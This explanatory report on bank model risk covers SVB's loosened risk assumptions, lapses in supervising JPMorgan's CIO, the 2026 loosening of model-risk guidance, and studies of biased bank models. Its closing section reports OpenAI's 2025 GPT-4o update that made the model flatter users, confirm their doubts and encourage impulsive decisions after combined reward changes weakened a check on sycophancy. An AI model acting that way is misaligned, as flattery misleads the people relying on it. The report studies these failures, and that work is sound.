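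SVB supported the change with a consultant's study of its deposits and its own staff's analysis, but the Federal Reserve considered this support poor. Many of the deposits were so new that the bank had little history for them, its customers were unlike those of other banks, and depositors tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly, as they were doing that spring. Client deposits began to fall in the same quarter. The change brought only temporary relief, and by October the bank's own chart showed that EVE had been outside its limits for most of the previous two years.

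The bank changed its assumptions again that October, in the stress test that estimated how much cash it would need if customers withdrew money rapidly. At the end of August, the test had shown a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. The new methods cut the estimated need by about $8 billion for unused loan commitments and $5 billion for payments during the day. The Federal Reserve could not establish what management intended. It noted that the changes made the test materially less conservative at a time of severe shortfalls, and concluded that changing assumptions was not an appropriate way to get back within limits.

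The people who changed the assumptions at SVB were entitled to do so, so the access controls that Two Sigma lacked would not have helped. SVB needed a competent person to ask whether the new assumptions were true. Its risk group worked with the business more than it challenged it. Internal audit had found problems with the interest-rate models since December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed. The bank did not back-test these models. In November 2022 supervisors told SVB that its simulations were unreliable because they had predicted a rise in net interest income (interest earned minus interest paid) when it had fallen.

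A bank can make such changes easier to notice by reporting separately how much of any fall in measured risk comes from its positions and how much from the model. In the hypothetical case, the report would show that the new duration accounts for the entire $1.8 billion reduction in the loss on EVE. Even a director who doesn't understand duration could then see that the bank hasn't sold anything. The bank can also keep the limit tied to the old assumption until an independent reviewer has accepted the new one. JPMorgan's reviewers could have used this safeguard too.

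This can work even if the old assumption is wrong. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion from SVB, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, when California's regulator closed it. Neither version of the stress test had come close to those amounts, but the older one showed a larger shortfall and so gave managers a stronger reason to raise cash the previous October.

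A bank can also stop disclosing a risk measure. Bloomberg Law reported that SVB had disclosed EVE voluntarily for a decade, then left it out without explanation from its last annual report, published two weeks before the bank failed.

The risk that brought SVB down predated the new deposit assumption. In a 2026 conference paper, Rosengren and Comati trace the mismatch between the bank's long-term assets and its unstable deposits back over 13 years. A continued breach might not have changed much, because managers had tolerated breaches for years and there is no evidence that they told the full board. But the new assumption came at a bad time, because between March and July 2022, as rates climbed, SVB was also removing the hedges that would have protected its income against rising rates. For part of that period, its main measure of long-term risk also understated that risk.

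## How bank examiners enforced the guidance, and what changed in 2026

Four months before SVB failed, supervisors told it that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable. They had no general law on models to enforce. SR 11-7 was guidance, and departing from it was not in itself illegal. Large banks still hired dozens of validators, in large part because examiners, the government supervisors who inspect banks, judged them against the guidance and had several ways to make them take it seriously.

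### How guidance came to bind

The Federal Reserve addressed SR 11-7 to the head of supervision at each regional Reserve Bank and intended it for examiners as much as for bankers. It wanted every bank it supervised to align its policies with the "supervisory expectations" in the text. The OCC likewise expected all national banks to change their practices where necessary, and it offered its examiners the help of economists and mathematicians with doctorates. Examiners whose experience is mainly in reviewing loans probably need that help to challenge the developer of a pricing model.

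Some examiners work inside the largest banks all year. They read internal reports, meet managers and choose which activities to examine in depth. From 2021, the OCC's handbook gave its examiners about 50 pages of procedures and control questions for inspecting model risk. Banks could read the handbook too, so they had good reason to prepare for likely questions, such as when each model had last been validated.

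If an examiner picks 20 models from a bank's inventory and finds six overdue for validation, the examiner can record a formal finding, which the OCC calls a "matter requiring attention". Management then has to commit to a remedy and a deadline, and the examiner later checks the result. Findings that stay open can lower the bank's supervisory rating, and a poor rating can hold up an acquisition. A business line head who would ignore a validator's memo may therefore act quickly when an examiner raises the same problem.

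The last resort is a legally binding enforcement order. An agency can't base one on guidance alone, but it can act against an "unsafe or unsound" practice, and an examiner could argue that relying on an unchecked model was such a practice. The orders JPMorgan accepted in January 2013 are the best-documented example. Besides the model failings that the OCC listed, the Federal Reserve's order dealt with risk limits in the Chief Investment Office (CIO), according to *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), a report by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The bank put 25 new, more detailed limits on the portfolio after it had lost the money.

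Supervisory findings are confidential, and the public usually learns about them only after something has gone badly wrong. The known cases therefore overrepresent supervision that came too late. If an examiner's finding led a bank to fix a model in time, there is probably no public record of it.

Stress tests gave banks a more immediate reason to care about the quality of their models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve began reviewing large banks' capital planning every year. Each bank used its own models to project its losses in a hypothetical recession. Supervisors could object to a plan because the planning was weak, even if the bank had enough capital, and an objection restricted the bank's dividends and share buybacks. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's plan, partly because of weaknesses in how the bank projected revenue and losses under stress, and Citigroup had to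 give up a planned dividend increase. In 2019 the Federal Reserve stopped objecting to most banks' plans for weak planning.

Between examinations, supervisors relied on the bank's own internal auditors. An examiner could read the auditors' reports on the bank's validations and model inventory, then concentrate on whatever looked weak. This saved a lot of time, but if the auditors wrongly judged an area to be sound, examiners could fail to check it.

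### The examinations that never took place

The New York Fed supervised JPMorgan as a whole, while the OCC supervised its national bank. The Federal Reserve OIG credited the New York Fed with noticing the risks in the CIO years before the losses, but none of the examinations planned or recommended between 2008 and 2010 took place. In 2008, the New York Fed's team planned a review of the CIO's trading. In August 2009, Federal Reserve staff who had taken part in a wider examination recommended a full examination of the CIO. In 2010, the New York team planned to examine the office's governance and risk management.

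The reasons were fairly ordinary. JPMorgan was absorbing Bear Stearns, supervisors had new capital rules to apply, and after the financial crisis too few examiners had the right expertise. JPMorgan was also healthier than its rivals, which made it hard for the team to argue for more staff. The CIO's credit derivatives did not look like a problem, since they brought in about $2.5 billion of revenue from 2007 through 2011.

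In the summer of 2011 the New York Fed reorganized its supervisors, and only two members of the team supervising JPMorgan stayed. Neither had worked on governance or market risk at the CIO. The new team put much of its effort into the stress test from November 2011 until February or March 2012. During those months the CIO switched to its new VaR model and roughly tripled its position.

Some of the people the inspector general interviewed defended this choice by saying the stress test had shown that JPMorgan could withstand losses about four and a half times as large as the CIO's. They were right that the bank was strong. The $6 billion loss was 4% of the roughly $150 billion of core capital it had at the end of 2011, and it still earned $21.3 billion in 2012. But a test of whether a bank would survive a recession does not show whether one of its offices can measure its own risk.

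The OIG thought the New York team had relied too heavily on JPMorgan's internal auditors. The auditors had rated the CIO's controls satisfactory in 2007 and completed another review in the first half of 2009. In August 2009, Federal Reserve staff concluded that the CIO still needed a full examination, which should have been a reason not to rely on the audit alone.

The team also failed to discuss its plans with the OCC, although Federal Reserve policy called for close cooperation. If the New York Fed lacked the staff to examine the CIO, the OCC might have done it. Responsibility was also unclear because the CIO traded through the London branch of the national bank but recorded the losing trades in a type of subsidiary that the Federal Reserve was mainly responsible for examining. Staff at the two agencies had different ideas of what such an examination involved.

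The inspector general said it could not predict whether the missing examinations would have exposed the weaknesses behind the loss. They could not have found an error in a VaR model that the CIO adopted only in January 2012. An examination in 2010 or 2011 might have found that the office's risk managers were too weak to challenge its traders, though this is a guess.

The report made ten recommendations, including that supervisors record why they had dropped a planned examination and tell someone senior, and that the New York Fed consider hiring more people who understood market risk and models. Federal Reserve officials disputed parts of the report, and the inspector general rejected several of their objections. But the Fed officials said they had acted on the recommendations or planned to, and senior officials at the two agencies had been coordinating their priorities since 2013.

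### SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 compared

In April 2026 the agencies made the guidance shorter, looser and harder for an examiner to use against a bank. The table compares the main provisions of the Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 text with those of the Federal Reserve's new letter. It omits the new, narrower definition of a model.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All banks the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their size, complexity and use of models | "Most relevant" to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones with significant exposure to model risk |
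| Status | Banks were to make their policies consistent with "supervisory expectations" | No enforceable standards, and no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Regular review | At least once a year for each model, and generally a full validation at a fixed interval | No set interval; timing depends on the model's purpose, method, changes and data |
| Independence | Validators generally had no role in developing or using the model | Quality depends on the rigor of the review, not on organizational structure |
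| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to stay objective, standing and influence |
| Changes to code | Only approved people could alter it, and the bank had to log every change | No counterpart |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible; the board or its delegates reviewed policies every year | No specific duties |
| Internal audit | Assessed the whole framework, including the inventory | Generally evaluates whether practices are rigorous and effective, where the bank uses audit for this |
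| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The agencies also changed their wording. They wrote "should" in almost every paragraph of the 2011 guidance. In the 2026 guidance, they mostly describe what "sound practice" involves, and they call a model inventory "common industry practice" instead of telling banks to keep one, as they did in 2011.

The agencies' promise not to criticize banks for non-compliance with the guidance follows rules they adopted in 2021, which already barred examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance. The agencies cite those rules in a footnote, where they also reserve the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds six overdue validations can therefore still object, but has to explain why the delay endangers the bank.

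That can be difficult before anything has gone wrong. Two Sigma took years to deal with its open parameter database, and for part of that time an examiner could not have pointed to any loss. Under SR 11-7, an examiner who found a similar database in a bank could at least cite the rule on code and ask why parameters deserved less protection. Under SR 26-2, the examiner has to argue from general principles.

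The missing sentence on code is probably the most serious omission for this reason. The requirement was cheap to follow and applied to banks of any size, and an auditor could test it in an afternoon by asking for the log. Few banks are likely to stop keeping a working log because the agencies dropped one sentence, and examiners still look at how banks control software changes in general. The omission matters more for a bank that never had good controls and now has one less reason to pay for them.

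### What survived, and what was already flexible

Much of the 2011 approach remains, including effective challenge. Validation still generally comes before first use and covers a model's design, monitoring and outcomes. Banks still have to consider errors that several models share, and the same principles apply to vendor models.

The old guidance was also less rigid than its reputation suggests. Banks could adapt it to their size, and developers could do some of the validation. Each year, the agencies asked only for a review of whether the model and its existing validation were still adequate. That review could simply confirm last year's work, so a short memo might have been enough for a stable scorecard.

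Some people read the guidance as a requirement to validate every model every year. In 2025 the OCC issued a bulletin telling community banks they did not have to. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes the bulletin as a correction of earlier misinterpretations and the first step in a broader review. The OCC also told its examiners not to criticize a bank solely for how often it validated its models, provided the schedule suited the bank's risks.

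This episode suggests that some of the burden came from how examiners and cautious bank staff applied the 2011 text rather than from the text itself. A compliance officer who isn't sure what an examiner will accept has reason to do more than the minimum, since examiners don't issue formal findings for validating a model too often. If so, shorter guidance may not reduce the work by much unless examiners also change their habits. It could even increase uncertainty, because a bank can no longer show that it has met a written minimum.

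### The dispute over loosening

The agencies attributed the revision to their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. The OCC (2026) announced it as part of a wider effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and base examinations on risk. The agencies also considered the ordinary internal controls of most banks below $30 billion adequate for the models those banks use. The revision addresses banks' complaints about excessive reviews of minor models. There is a good safety argument for that part of the change, since banks can use the time saved on a marketing model to review the model that sets their capital.

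Regulators also narrowed what examiners can do about the problems they find. On 27 August 2026, the OCC and FDIC finalized standards that direct examiners toward material financial risks and limit supervisory lookbacks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The OCC revised its policy on matters requiring attention and published it for the first time. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC may still take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not lead to action against a community bank.

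These changes may matter more than SR 26-2, because the guidance got its force from formal findings. Their effect will depend largely on how examiners interpret "material". The CIO's eventual loss was very large, but it never threatened JPMorgan's solvency, and the portfolio had made money until 2012. An examiner in 2010 who had to show a material financial risk before raising a finding might have struggled, even though the office's weak risk management already justified concern.

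Critics have focused on AI. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. Federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite, Pape (2026) wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

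The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to work out the risks of AI, especially agents, for themselves. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak support for the objection because the count isn't limited to banks, and the number of such lawsuits in 2021 must have been tiny, since ChatGPT came out only in late 2022.

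The objection is stronger than the statistic. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because it was new and changing quickly. That is a fair reason not to write detailed rules, but it doesn't justify leaving out general principles such as independent review, which don't depend on the technology. Leaving the controls to each bank's judgment gives careless banks very little direction, though it changes little for careful ones.

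### What examiners now use for generative AI

When the agencies issued the new guidance, they said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future". According to the OCC, the request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It is unclear whether the agencies have published it. The request would only collect comments, and any new guidance would come later.

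State supervisors acted before federal agencies. On 16 September 2026, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the states' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, but most of the very largest banks have national charters, so the playbook mainly reaches smaller institutions, including many that SR 26-2 generally leaves out. The playbook covers generative AI, and PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) presented it as a clearer view of what examiners may ask while federal agencies had yet to fill the gap.

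Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, doubted that examiners needed to wait for new federal guidance, arguing that they already had tools for making sure AI systems operate safely (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*).

The OCC issued its own framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), as Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026. The title uses the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, so the framework also covers ordinary AI systems. Its 16 components range from privacy and cybersecurity to testing and internal audit. The OCC tells examiners to ask how AI affects risks that banks already manage, such as bad loans or failed operations, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly. It used AI to help prepare the text, which a person then reviewed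 and approved.

The OCC's framework is for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The firm's summary describes most of the practices as things a bank "may" do. SR 11-7 also lacked the force of law but became binding in practice through examiners' questions, and this framework could too. But OCC examiners now face tighter limits on what they can criticize, so a bank that answers their questions poorly has less to fear.

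Suppose a bank lets an AI agent refund disputed card charges of up to $200 and prepare larger refunds for staff to approve. An examiner using the framework might first ask whether the bank has written down which customer records the agent can read, when the bank would suspend it, and what it may do. For example, the agent may issue refunds but not raise a customer's credit limit.

The examiner might then look at the people who oversee the agent. An employee reviews each refund above $200 before the bank pays it, an arrangement known as human-in-the-loop. For smaller refunds, an employee watches the agent work and can stop it, which is known as human-on-the-loop. That employee needs the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. If a fault makes the agent issue 50 wrong refunds a minute and the employee takes ten minutes to notice, the bank could pay out up to $100,000 (500 refunds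 of up to $200 each). A cap on refunds per minute would protect the bank better than a second employee watching the same screen.

Under the framework, a bank may reassess the agent's risks after a material change and update the record of what the agent is allowed to do. If the vendor replaces the language model behind the refund agent, the bank could repeat its tests before letting the new version pay anyone. SR 11-7 required something similar after a material change to a conventional model, but the change now happens at another company. The OCC accepts that banks may need to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks when they depend on models that a vendor updates continuously. The bank would first have to make sure that the vendor reports each update, or detect updates itself by running a fixed set of old disputes through the refund agent every day.

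## Whether validation made bank models better

Loosening the guidance does harm only if validation was improving models. Economists have studied the models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements, most of which had passed some form of validation, and found that many understated risk. Supervisors and government auditors have examined validation itself and found a lot of unfinished work. None of them compared validated models with similar unvalidated ones, so the evidence on whether validation helped is indirect.

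### German banks' default estimates

In 2007, new international rules known as Basel II let German banks apply to use their own models to set how much capital they needed for their loans. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks using their own models needed more capital for a loan if its estimated chance of default was higher, while under the standard approach the requirement for an ordinary company loan did not depend on the bank's model.

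*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses loan records from 2008 to 2012 to study the 45 banks that adopted the new approach. The banks moved their loan portfolios to it one at a time, as supervisors approved the models for each. A company could therefore have one loan from a bank whose capital depended on the bank's own default estimate and another from a bank whose capital did not yet. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year.

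For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the probability of default were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements. At the median estimate of 0.38%, a bank needed €5.19 million of capital for an unsecured loan of €100 million. Without the gap, it would have needed between €5.85 million and €6.09 million.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. Each year, 2.1% to 3.0% of the loans in approved portfolios defaulted, while the banks' estimates averaged 1.8%. In the quarter of loans that looked safest, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. In the portfolios still waiting for approval, the estimates roughly matched defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high after that. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the capital requirement for the unsecured part of the approved portfolios had reflected actual defaults, the banks would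 have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76%.

Supervisors approved these models only after a bank had used them internally for at least three years. The bank then had to validate each model every year and adjust it if its estimates disagreed with actual defaults. The approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, but this can't be credited to validation because banks submitted their best models first. A model can also rank borrowers correctly while underestimating the risk of every one. If it gives two companies a 0.2% and a 0.4% chance of default when the true figures are 0.4% and 0.8%, it still ranks them perfectly.

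The bias did not seem to come from anyone altering the models, since estimates for existing customers did not fall significantly when their loans moved to the new approach. It was worse for new loans. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have become less willing to enter unfavorable judgments, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's management. A validator who checked only the formula and the code would have found nothing wrong.

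The study shows that approval and yearly validation did not prevent a large bias. It can't show how much they reduced the bias, because a model gained approval and began to affect capital at the same time.

### Banks that were short of capital

A bank with little capital to spare gains more from a low risk estimate, so if incentives bias the estimates, its estimates should be lower than other banks'. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested this on syndicated loans, which several banks share. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan, using estimates from 15 banks in the United States, some foreign-owned, for 14,870 loan facilities between 2010 and 2013.

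Banks with less capital reported less risk. Their estimates of default probability were as much as one percentage point lower than those of high-capital banks, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by 33%. The link remained when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between banks, such as any tendency to be more optimistic. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reached the same conclusion.

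The sample mixes banks that already had approval for their models with banks still in a trial period, so it doesn't cleanly test validated models. Disagreement between banks also doesn't prove bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large US banks and found that their risk estimates for shared loans differed widely, but only a few banks were consistently high or low.

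Trading models allow a sharper test because losses arrive daily. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. A correct 99% VaR model should have about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. The overall average was close to that, at 0.54, but it combines averages of 0.09 in the calm years before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterward.

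When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. The financial crisis might explain this without the bank having understated its risk on purpose, since the crisis could have hurt the bank's capital and exposed a weak model at the same time. A second test therefore compared banks on either side of the boundary between the Basel Committee's green and amber zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would move it into the amber zone, while a bank already in that zone has less reason to avoid another. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. A fifth exception is also some evidence of a worse model, but model quality is unlikely to change that sharply between four exceptions and five.

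Begley and colleagues also found that when banks were short of capital, their reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility, which may have been how they underreported risk. Modelers have some freedom in choosing the volatility assumption, and a validator can check whether the bank chose it the same way as the year before.

The two studies of loans found the largest bias among different borrowers. Under the Basel formula, required capital rises steeply with the default estimate at first and then more slowly. German banks understated default risk most, in proportion, for the safest borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks' bias was greater for riskier borrowers, where a bank needs a larger cut to save the same amount. If the formula can explain either pattern, then neither is strong evidence of motive. The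 link between bias and a bank's own shortage of capital is better evidence, because it appeared in all three studies.

Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, used hand-collected data on revisions to risk models and concluded that the penalties banks actually faced gave them only weak incentives to improve their models and failed to deter misreporting.

All this research covers models for which a low estimate saves the bank money. A bank gains nothing from a fraud model that misses fraud, so bank models in general are probably less biased than these findings suggest. The findings are a better guide to models whose results determine how strictly someone else treats the bank.

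### What the European Central Bank found

In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, launched a review of the models these banks used to calculate capital. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. The ECB expected its limits on models, together with changes it approved during the review, to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a basic requirement of 8%, that is €22 billion more capital.

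Even so, the ECB concluded that banks could generally keep using their models. Some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently, so a bank could be faulted for doing what its previous supervisor wanted. The 12% also doesn't measure the average error in bank models, because the inspectors concentrated on the most important credit models and on topics likely to cause trouble, and the ECB imposed limits only where a model's capital requirement was too low.

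The ECB's review of governance at 55 banks also led to 45 formal findings, 14 of them on internal validation, more than on any other topic. Validators often lacked some of the necessary tests or adequate thresholds for judging the results, and in some cases they were not properly independent. Inspectors also found problems with validation or governance in every investigation of counterparty models, which estimate losses if the other party to a trade fails to pay. The problems were severe in 60% of cases.

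Banks' own validators had therefore either missed many defects or failed to get them fixed. The figures don't show which, and the difference matters because validators who miss defects need more skill or time, while those whose findings aren't acted on need more authority. Outside inspection could still change models that banks had already validated, since 74% of the 253 decisions that followed the review restricted or modified the use of a model.

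### The Federal Reserve's own validators

The Federal Reserve also builds models, which it uses in its annual stress tests to project large banks' losses in a recession. Its head of supervision expected these models to meet the standards of SR 11-7. Two sets of auditors checked whether they did, and their reports describe how validation worked inside the Fed.

The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015) reported that about 85 employees validated the Fed's stress testing models alongside their normal jobs in the 2014–15 round. They had two months for the main review and three more weeks to check the developers' responses to the most serious findings. Developers could still change a model after that, and several validators said they had been unable to review such changes before the model went into use. Some didn't know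 the changes had been made.

The Federal Reserve's validation unit had found a "significantly elevated risk of error" in models that developers changed substantially after the review period, which it blamed on the lack of time for testing and validation. This is the closest the evidence comes to comparing checked and unchecked work, and it favors checking. But models that need major changes at the last minute were probably worse to begin with, so the comparison is not fair. The inspector general's report gives no error counts for either group.

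The inspector general's staff also interviewed ten validators. Nine said something had limited their work, such as late access to data, poor documentation or too little time, but only three had mentioned any limits in their written reports. One team had decided not to validate a vendor's model because it was widely used and therefore trusted, although SR 11-7 required the same rigor for vendor models. The team left that decision out of its report, so a manager who read it would have assumed that somebody had checked the model.

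Ten people are a small sample, and they worked for a supervisor, not a bank. The standard report form also had no section for limits on the validation, which helps explain why the reports didn't mention them. The Federal Reserve added that section in 2015. It was also replacing the part-time arrangement with a permanent staff, after its own review found that large banks generally had full-time validators working all year.

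A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that when the 2015 models went into use, developers had either not addressed 24 of the validators' high-risk findings or had made changes that nobody had yet validated (*Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals*, 2016). Another 71 findings, of lower risk, had been open for at least a year. The head of supervision could let developers postpone a fix, for example if it needed a major redesign or data they didn't have, so some of these delays were deliberate.

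One open recommendation concerned the balances model, which projects the size of banks' assets and supplies inputs to almost every other model in the stress test. In 2014, validators asked its developers to test how much the final capital ratios depended on its assumptions about each bank's market share and mix of loans. The developers had not done so by July 2016. Federal Reserve staff explained that the assumptions implemented a policy decision. GAO replied that this did not justify leaving their effects untested, and it was surely right, since a policy can have unintended consequences.

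GAO also criticized the Federal Reserve for validating the models one by one without measuring the uncertainty in their combined result. GAO's *Federal Reserve Recommendations* reports that, as of March 2020, the Federal Reserve had still not fully carried out GAO's recommendations on the stress tests. If the agency that wrote the guidance had this much trouble following it, many banks probably did too.

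### How to recognize box-ticking

Validation becomes box-ticking when it produces the required records but has no effect on the models or how people use them. An outsider can't observe a validator's motives but can look for four signs, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What an auditor could check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews never change a model | How many findings led to a new version, a limit on use or a rejection | Developers fix most defects before they submit a model |
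| Staff write documents for examiners | Whether a new employee can rerun the model from the document alone | Examiners and new employees need much the same information |
| Annual reviews reaffirm the last one | How much of the text is new, and whether it includes new data or tests | A stable model may need little attention |
| Trivial and vital models get equal effort | Hours spent per model in each tier | A small model may be new or unusually complicated |

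The first sign is the best documented. The Federal Reserve's 71 repeat findings, the unenforced condition on JPMorgan's VaR model, and the unreviewed change tickets at Two Sigma all fit it. These cases do not prove that validation was useless in those organizations, because other findings may have led to fixes. To judge that, an auditor would need to know what share of all findings led to changes.

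There is little evidence for the second sign. One bank told GAO that it hired consultants for tasks including documentation and technical writing. This could mean that the developers don't use the documents themselves, or only that they don't write well.

The inspector general found a risk in annual reviews but did not prove that they had failed. Many of the ten validators had reviewed the same model in consecutive years, and six stressed the need for fresh scrutiny. A validator who accepted an assumption last year has to admit a mistake to reject it this year. Rotating validators helps, but it is hard to arrange when only a few people understand the model.

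Banks complained to Risk.net about excessive reviews of minor models, which points to the fourth sign, but they gave no figures on hours. The Federal Reserve avoided this fault in its own program by ranking its models by risk and adjusting the extent of each review accordingly. Its validators failed in a different way when they skipped the vendor model and a report implied that the work had been done.

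### What validation cost

Nobody seems to have a good figure for the cost of validation alone. GAO interviewed 19 banking companies about the stress tests, which required banks to build and validate their own models. Six of the larger companies estimated their yearly stress-test costs. The lowest estimate was $4 million to $7 million, the highest was more than $90 million, and half were between $15 million and $30 million. Smaller companies gave figures from about $250,000 to $2 million. The companies said they did not track stress-test costs separately, and their estimates also include data, technology and planning, so the figures are only rough upper limits on the cost of validation.

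Another estimate, based on staffing, is about $29 million a year, assuming each of the 115 validators at RMA's average large bank costs $250,000 in pay and overheads. Model owners and developers also spend time answering questions and keeping records. Averages from Deloitte, which sells advice on such work, imply that a large bank has an inventory with about 23,000 entries to keep up to date.

It is harder to put a monetary value on delay. The Federal Reserve's timetable allowed up to 11 weeks for a model with serious findings, including the time to check the fixes. In Germany, banks had up to five years to move all their portfolios to the new approach, and some models waited because supervisors couldn't examine them all at once. Fixing models took longer than reviewing them. The ECB gave banks 12 to 18 months to complete more than 40% of the remedies it ordered, less time for about a quarter,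 and more time for the rest.

### Whether the benefits were worth it

The industry argues that validation delayed useful models and took skilled people away from better work. If a new fraud model would save a bank $2 million a month, a three-month wait for a validator costs the bank $6 million, and no report records the loss. Validators may also be too cautious, because people blame them for approving a bad model but rarely for delaying a good one. A bank might keep an outdated model because replacing it would require a full validation. Two of the companies GAO interviewed said there were too few qualified people to meet the demand created by the stress tests.

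A bank that spends $29 million a year on validators breaks even if they prevent one loss the size of JPMorgan's $6 billion loss about every 200 years. Validators may well achieve that at a bank with large trading positions. At a bank whose worst plausible model error would cost $50 million, preventing disasters would not justify the same budget.

Delay in approving a model can also be useful. German banks wanted quick approval because it would lower their capital requirements. The approved models went on to understate defaults by a wide margin, so each month that supervisors held one back left the bank with more capital to absorb losses. This was costly for the bank, but it protected depositors and the taxpayers who might have had to rescue it.

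Validation may also deter people from submitting bad models. A developer who knows that a validator will rerun the tests on different data has less reason to choose flattering data. Companies told GAO that the stress tests as a whole had improved their data, their risk management and sometimes their loan pricing. Several had previously left each business unit to assess its own risks. These benefits came from a much larger program than validation, and the companies were speaking to an official auditor, but they had no obvious reason to praise a process they also described as expensive.

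The case for validation is therefore strongest for the few models that could do serious damage, especially where the people who build or use them gain from a particular answer. There is least reason to validate minor models whose users would soon notice an error and want it fixed.

### The missing comparison group

Suppose 2% of a bank's borrowers default each year and its validated model predicts 1.5%. A researcher would report that validation had failed to prevent the bias, but couldn't tell from these figures whether validation had reduced it. Without validation, the model might have predicted 1%, in which case the validators halved the error, or it might have predicted 1.5% anyway, in which case they didn't reduce it.

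Counts of findings are just as ambiguous. The ECB's 5,800 findings could reflect poor models, thorough inspectors or strict rules. If a bank's validators find fewer problems each year, its models may be getting better or its validators more timid. Validation may also deter developers from submitting weak models for review, but the models they drop leave no record.

The evidence shows that formal approval and regular validation are not enough to make a model's estimates trustworthy when the bank gains from low ones, though validation may still have had some effect.

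The 2026 revision of the rules might allow a comparison, since it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Researchers could track model errors at banks just above and just below that size. They would need confidential data, and the difference might be small, because smaller banks can keep their old practices and larger ones also face looser guidance.

A bank could run a better test itself. It could take 200 low-risk models that are due for full validation, choose 100 at random to validate now, and only monitor the others. After two years, validators who don't know which group a model was in could examine all 200, and the bank could compare the number and cost of the errors in the two groups. This would show whether routine validation of low-risk models is worthwhile. The bank could not safely run the same trial on the models that set its capital, because half of them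 would go without full validation for two years.

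## How AI labs review changes to models in training

Government auditors had access to the Federal Reserve's model validation program and counted the findings its modelers had not resolved. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for an AI lab. Outsiders rely mostly on the labs' own documents, which describe tests on finished models in far more detail than checks on the training that produced them.

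Tests on a finished model can show that the model flatters its users, but finding out why requires knowing which data, reward signals and settings went into the training run, and who changed them. A lab that examines only the finished model will also miss any fault it has no test for.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

OpenAI's account of one bad release is probably the best public description of how a lab turns small training changes into a product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

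According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff often test many minor adjustments to training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The update examined there combined changes meant to use user feedback, memory and newer data better. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

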